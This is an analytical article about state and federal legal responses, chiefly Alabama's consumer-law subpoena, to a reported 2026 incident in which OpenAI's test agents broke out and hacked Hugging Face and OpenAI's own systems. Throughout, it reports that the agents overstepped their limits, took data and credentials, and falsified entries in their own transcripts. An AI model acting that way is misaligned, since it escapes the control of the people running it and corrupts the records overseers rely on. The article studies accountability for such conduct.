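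Whether general consumer law would survive a federal override depends on its wording. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) described the June draft as covering state laws "related to AI development". Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act dates from 1981 and does not mention AI, but a broadly worded override might still cover it. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the US Supreme Court stopped Texas from using its general consumer law against misleading airline fare advertisements because Congress had overridden state laws "relating to" airline rates. OpenAI could make the same argument if Congress used similarly broad words about AI and left out an exception for general laws.

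An order to stop hacking tests would be the most vulnerable to legal challenge, since it would directly control how OpenAI develops its models. A penalty for misleading ChatGPT's customers would be easier to defend as ordinary consumer protection.

The fifteen attorneys general did not mention a federal override in their letter, but they wrote that states "will step in" when OpenAI endangers their citizens. Announcing the subpoena, Steve Marshall of Alabama said that states "have to act to protect their consumers" while leaving room for innovation and American competitiveness. In September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). An attorney general can want federal rules and still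 oppose losing the power to enforce state law.

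## From the letter to Alabama's subpoena

In response to the attorneys general, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the company was reviewing the breach with outside advisers and that its board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review, Mack reported. Once the review was complete, the spokesperson said, OpenAI would give a technical report to the attorneys general and other authorities and publish its findings.

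Little of this resulted from the letter. In July, before the attorneys general wrote, OpenAI had already promised a technical report, so the only new part was the promise to send it to them. The spokesperson also did not address their specific demands. The statement did not confirm that OpenAI had stopped deleting records, explain how it would protect staff who reported problems, or mention the hacking tests.

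*OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (Gold, 2026) quotes a very similar statement from 24 August, the day Alabama announced its subpoena. This time OpenAI promised the report to "relevant government authorities" and mentioned neither the attorneys general nor the board committee. It published the report two days later.

### How much OpenAI disclosed in August

In its press release, the Iowa Attorney General's office called for "transparency and accountability" but did not specify what OpenAI should publish. The August reports added a great deal to what the public knew on 3 August. OpenAI gave dates for the escape, explained what each model had done and admitted that staff had misjudged earlier alerts. It also let METR and Redwood Research publish an explanation of the agents' motive that differed from its own, which suggests that their analysis was somewhat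 independent.

But OpenAI did not release the underlying records, including the logs that the House members had requested in August. In his letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) called the company's reply to the members insufficient. He objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not a public release. He added that the investigators could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, so they could not examine the message boards from May or the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

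The investigators saw even less than those dates suggest, because they had almost nothing from before OpenAI rebuilt the compromised service in early July. OpenAI's own report covered May, June and late July, but METR and Redwood Research could not check most of that account.

Casar also listed questions that he considered unanswered. Most of them overlap with records that the attorneys general had asked OpenAI to keep.

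| What Casar wanted to know | What OpenAI had disclosed by 2 September |
|---|---|
| How often models had reached the internet without permission | Several cases from May to July, but no total |
| Whether earlier tests had run with monitoring disconnected | Neither a confirmation nor a denial |
| How OpenAI had classified the models under its safety framework, and whether the required safeguards were in place | No answer, according to Casar |
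| How often models used inside the company had overstepped their limits in the past year | No answer, according to Casar |
| Whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any agency about the breach | Its reply named no agency |
| What instructions and scoring incentives the agents received | A description in both reports, but not the original text |
| What happened to the data and credentials that agents took | Details of some files, but no full account |

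The question about the safety framework could matter to a state because the framework is a published commitment. In the August letter posted by the Office of Rep. Casar, the House members wrote that OpenAI had released a model in February without certain safeguards that the framework prescribed, although it had rated the model high risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's stated reason was that the model could not work independently over long periods. If the company had applied the same reasoning to the models in the July test, a state could compare OpenAI's actions with its commitments in the framework.

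Boone reported that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri described an "extensive and transparent effort" since the breach and cited the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. OpenAI has a good reason not to publish raw logs, which contain working attack methods and other people's login details. That is a weaker reason to withhold the logs from officials who can keep them confidential, and it does not explain why OpenAI did not publish the total number of incidents.

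California later alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the 80 may have happened or come to light after August, so the gap doesn't prove that the August reports were incomplete when OpenAI published them. On the public evidence, OpenAI was fairly open about the attack on Hugging Face but much less open about how often its other tests had gone wrong.

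### How the subpoena follows the letter

The Alabama Attorney General's subpoena, *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation*, is dated 20 August. An assistant attorney general sent it by certified mail to Che Chang, OpenAI's general counsel. Steve Marshall announced it on 24 August, which is why some reports give that date. OpenAI had to respond by 10:00 on Monday 14 September, a day before Casar's new deadline.

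Alabama clearly worked from the coalition's letter when it wrote the subpoena, although it might have investigated without the letter. The Next Web counted six requests that repeat the letter almost verbatim, and two of them keep the square brackets that marked the letter's changes to OpenAI's sentences. The Alabama Attorney General's Office also wrote in its announcement that the investigation "comes after" the letter, but that by itself shows only the order of events.

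Alabama seems to have begun drafting the subpoena quickly. It defined the breach partly by OpenAI's blog post as it stood on 6 August, three days after the letter, and by Hugging Face's timeline as it stood on 19 August. Because these versions are fixed, OpenAI could not narrow the subpoena by editing its post.

The table compares the sixteen requests with the letter's eleven categories.

| Alabama's request | Closest category in the letter | What changed |
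|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify everyone involved in the breach or the testing that led to it | 11 (personnel) | Asks for names and contact details, and leaves out people who only knew of the breach |
| 2. All documents on the breach or that testing | 1 (the breach) | Adds the testing |
| 3. Identify every system, account and service involved | None, though 1 mentions other accounts | New list that OpenAI must compile |
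| 4. Materials on how OpenAI discovered the breach | 2 (discovery) | Almost the same wording |
| 5. Describe the safety measures for that testing | None | New written explanation |
| 6. Documents on those measures | 9 (safety policies) | Covers one set of tests |
| 7. Materials on the unreleased model | 3 (the model) | Little change |
| 8. Identify everyone who raised a concern about any test | 10 (complaints) | Asks for names |
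| 9. Documents on those people's concerns | 10 (complaints) | Leaves out warnings from outsiders |
| 10. Documents showing the harm to any person | None | New |
| 11. Other incidents in which models found or used login details | 5 (exposed logins) | No longer requires that the details were publicly exposed |
| 12. Other break-ins by models | 7 (prior break-ins) | Replaces "prior" with "other", so it includes later ones |
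| 13. Notes for future versions | 8 (notes) | Almost the same wording |
| 14. Safety policies for any evaluation | 9 (safety policies) | Adds concerns that such policies were missing |
| 15. Use of publicly exposed login details | 5 (exposed logins) | Same wording, and overlaps with request 11 |
| 16. Advanced hacking tests, including ExploitGym | 6 (hacking tests) | Same wording |

The new requests would help Alabama build a case. Investigators would learn from OpenAI's response to request 3 where to look for records outside the company. The response to request 5 would commit OpenAI to one account of its precautions, which investigators could compare with its internal messages. Request 10 covers only documents "sufficient to ascertain" the harm, so OpenAI would not have to produce every email that mentions it.

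The subpoena has no separate request for category 4 of the letter, which covers internal reviews and public statements. OpenAI still has to produce most of this material under request 2, because Alabama defines "relating to" broadly enough to include documents that comment on the breach. The omission is surprising in a consumer-protection investigation. Drafts of OpenAI's public statements would be among the best evidence of deception, and a company searching a huge number of documents may leave until last anything the state has not specifically mentioned. Alabama also did not ask for advertising, sales material or customer contracts, where it would be most likely to find a misleading promise about safety.

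Request 2 also covers the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own systems, because Alabama defines the breach to include any unauthorised access by an OpenAI model in July 2026.

The subpoena uses "agent" in two senses, which could cause confusion. Requests 1 and 8 ask OpenAI to identify every "employee, officer, and agent" involved, using the word in the legal sense of someone who acts for a company. Requests 11 and 12 use it for software. Alabama presumably did not intend Requests 1 and 8 to cover 700 AI agents, but OpenAI's lawyers would be wise to state in their response how they interpret the word.

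### What OpenAI now had to do

The letter warned OpenAI that it might have to defend the loss of a record in court. The subpoena imposed duties with a deadline. The attorney general issued it under Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which lets him demand evidence before filing a lawsuit. *Section 8-19-9* (2023) of the Code of Alabama allows subpoenas for "relevant papers, documents, and physical evidence" to investigate possible violations of the act.

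The instructions order OpenAI not to destroy or lose anything that may be relevant, including documents it withholds as privileged, and to notify the attorney general's office immediately if it loses or destroys any. OpenAI also has to search material that others hold on its behalf, which could include the working files of its lawyers and of CrowdStrike. If it later finds or receives more documents that fit a request, it should hand those over too.

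#### Accounting for what is gone

If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must describe it, name its author and recipients, identify who was responsible for destroying it, and explain when, how and why they did so. The Iowa Attorney General and the other signatories had not asked for anything like this.

The requirement has no start date, so Alabama could ask about a log that expired in early July, probably before OpenAI had a duty to keep it. Alabama would learn from a full response whether OpenAI copied the compromised machines before wiping them, and who or what deleted the programs that agents had created inside its systems on 19 July.

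Describing every expired log file by title and author would be impractical. A reasonable compromise would be one entry for each type of record, giving the deletion schedule, the dates affected and the name of the person who controlled the setting. OpenAI could also give details of anything that somebody deleted by hand after 5 July.

#### The sworn statement

Whoever compiled the response must sign an affidavit swearing that OpenAI searched diligently, that the response is complete and correct as far as they know, and that the company withheld nothing except privileged material. They must also attach a list of the people who prepared the response and those who could testify about it.

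One paragraph of Alabama's form would be difficult for anyone at OpenAI to sign honestly, because it states that no document or information in the company's possession has been "concealed, withheld, mutilated, falsified, or by any other means altered". OpenAI's AI agents had falsified entries in some of their own transcripts before the investigation began, and the paragraph makes no exception for records falsified by the company's own software. Alabama was presumably worried about tampering by people, and the form looks like a standard one (the space for the notary still has the year 2025). The signatory should add an explanation and identify the affected transcripts.

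#### The format

Alabama's technical instructions suit emails and memos better than agents' records. The state asks for each document as a series of numbered page images, with no more than 1,000 images in a folder. If 1,200 transcripts average 5 million tokens each, they would fill about 8 million pages at 3,000 characters a page. Investigators could hardly use transcripts in that form.

The instructions let OpenAI supply databases in their original format, with whatever is needed to read them, and agree on a different format with the attorney general's office. OpenAI should ask for a different format before converting anything. Alabama also wants a checksum for each file.

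### How Alabama could enforce the subpoena

If OpenAI disobeys the subpoena "without lawful excuse", the attorney general can ask a court to order it to comply. If OpenAI then disobeyed that order, it could be in contempt of court, which judges can punish with fines. Section 8-19-9 contains no fine for ignoring the subpoena itself, and The Next Web found no penalty in the subpoena either.

A company can therefore wait for the state to go to court and raise its objections there. Suing first to block the subpoena is harder. In 2014 Mississippi's attorney general, Jim Hood, sent Google a 79-page subpoena under the state's consumer law. Google persuaded a federal judge to block it, but in *Google v. Hood* (2016) an appeals court lifted the block because the subpoena had no force until a state court enforced it. In 2025 another appeals court upheld an order against Ken Paxton of Texas, who had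 demanded records from the watchdog group Media Matters. The group had shown that Paxton was probably retaliating against it for its journalism, and OpenAI has no obvious claim of that kind.

OpenAI's most promising objection is that the subpoena is too broad, which matters more now that its staff would have to find and review the records. Requests 8, 11 and 12 have no time limit. Request 14 covers the safety of every evaluation OpenAI has run, including those with no connection to hacking. A judge might narrow these requests but would probably enforce most of the ones about the breach. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the US Supreme Court upheld an investigative demand because it was within the agency's authority, was not too indefinite and sought reasonably relevant information. State courts often use a similar test, which is easier for an investigator to meet than the standards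 for a lawsuit.

OpenAI could also object that the requests never mention Alabama's consumers, though that omission matters less in an investigation than in a lawsuit. Or it could question whether an Alabama court has jurisdiction over a company in San Francisco.

More narrowly, OpenAI could argue that the requests to "identify" and "describe" (1, 3, 5 and 8) go beyond the statute, because section 8-19-9 mentions papers, documents and physical evidence but not written answers to questions. Alabama could reply that the section also lets it summon people and put them under oath, so written answers would save witnesses from travelling to Montgomery. Even if OpenAI won, it would gain little, because the state could find most of the same facts in the documents.

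Confidentiality gives both sides a reason to negotiate. Section 8-19-9 does not itself guarantee that an investigation's documents stay secret, and OpenAI would reasonably want a guarantee before handing over transcripts that show how to break into computer systems.

### Whether OpenAI complied

It is unclear whether OpenAI met the 14 September deadline, objected or negotiated more time. The August coverage of the subpoena predates the deadline, and companies usually negotiate such matters in private. OpenAI may also have complied by sending only some of the documents that day, since the technical instructions provide for delivery in several "waves". If Marshall asked a court to enforce the subpoena, that would be clear evidence of a dispute.

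California's experience offers a clue, though it involves a different subpoena and the account comes from only one side. In its lawsuit, the state alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" its investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state as saying it received blog posts, a "smattering" of public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Pusateri told the Associated Press that OpenAI had engaged "constructively" with California's attorney general and would continue to do so. The letters and document lists the two sides exchanged would show whose description is fairer.

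If OpenAI gave Alabama the same kind of response, it would have partly answered requests 3 and 5, because its technical report describes many of the affected systems and some of the precautions. It would have fallen far short of answering request 2, which asks for all documents on the breach.

### The other fourteen signatories

It is also unclear whether any of the other fourteen offices has opened a formal investigation, because they can do so without announcing it. They may be waiting to see what Alabama obtains.

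Two disputes between these states and OpenAI began before the breach, so they did not result from the letter. Florida, one of the fifteen, sued OpenAI and Altman in June. Gold reports that the case concerns whether ChatGPT is safe for minors. Mack reported that Republican attorneys general had also written to Altman in May to ask about OpenAI's nonprofit status.

### California and Delaware

California opened its investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation of the breach alongside broader monitoring of whether AI companies obey California law. Nothing in that description suggests that the fifteen attorneys general prompted the investigation, and they had no authority over California's office.

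Rob Bonta sued 47 days after serving that subpoena. Xinhua reports that the defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and that the state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of its Unfair Competition Law. The state also wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained improperly. The lawsuit lets California demand documents and question witnesses under a judge's supervision, so it no longer has to rely on its investigative subpoena.

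Delaware has also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, as Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. The state's Department of Justice had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier.

That approval may give Delaware an advantage over Alabama. Delaware and California negotiated conditions with OpenAI before the restructuring, including a role for the board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI mentioned in its reply to the letter. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, argues that the commitments cover the kinds of decisions that led to the breach, such as how to supervise an untested model and how soon to resume testing. If OpenAI broke one of those commitments, Delaware might have a case without having to show that anyone misled a consumer.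 The committee's minutes from June and July would be important evidence because they should show whether its members knew about the earlier alerts.

### Federal inquiries

Members of Congress have pursued the breach separately. The House members called for hearings and a full investigation in their August letter, which does not mention the attorneys general. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs subcommittee also wrote to Altman for answers. These letters are requests and do not compel the company to respond, though a congressional committee can issue a subpoena.

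The Federal Trade Commission could compel OpenAI to produce documents. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports from around 30 September that the agency was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other AI developers. Gold notes that Meta and Anthropic had also disclosed unsanctioned actions by their systems during cybersecurity tests. A federal investigation of several developers could show whether OpenAI's precautions were unusually poor or typical of the industry, which Alabama could not learn from OpenAI's records alone.
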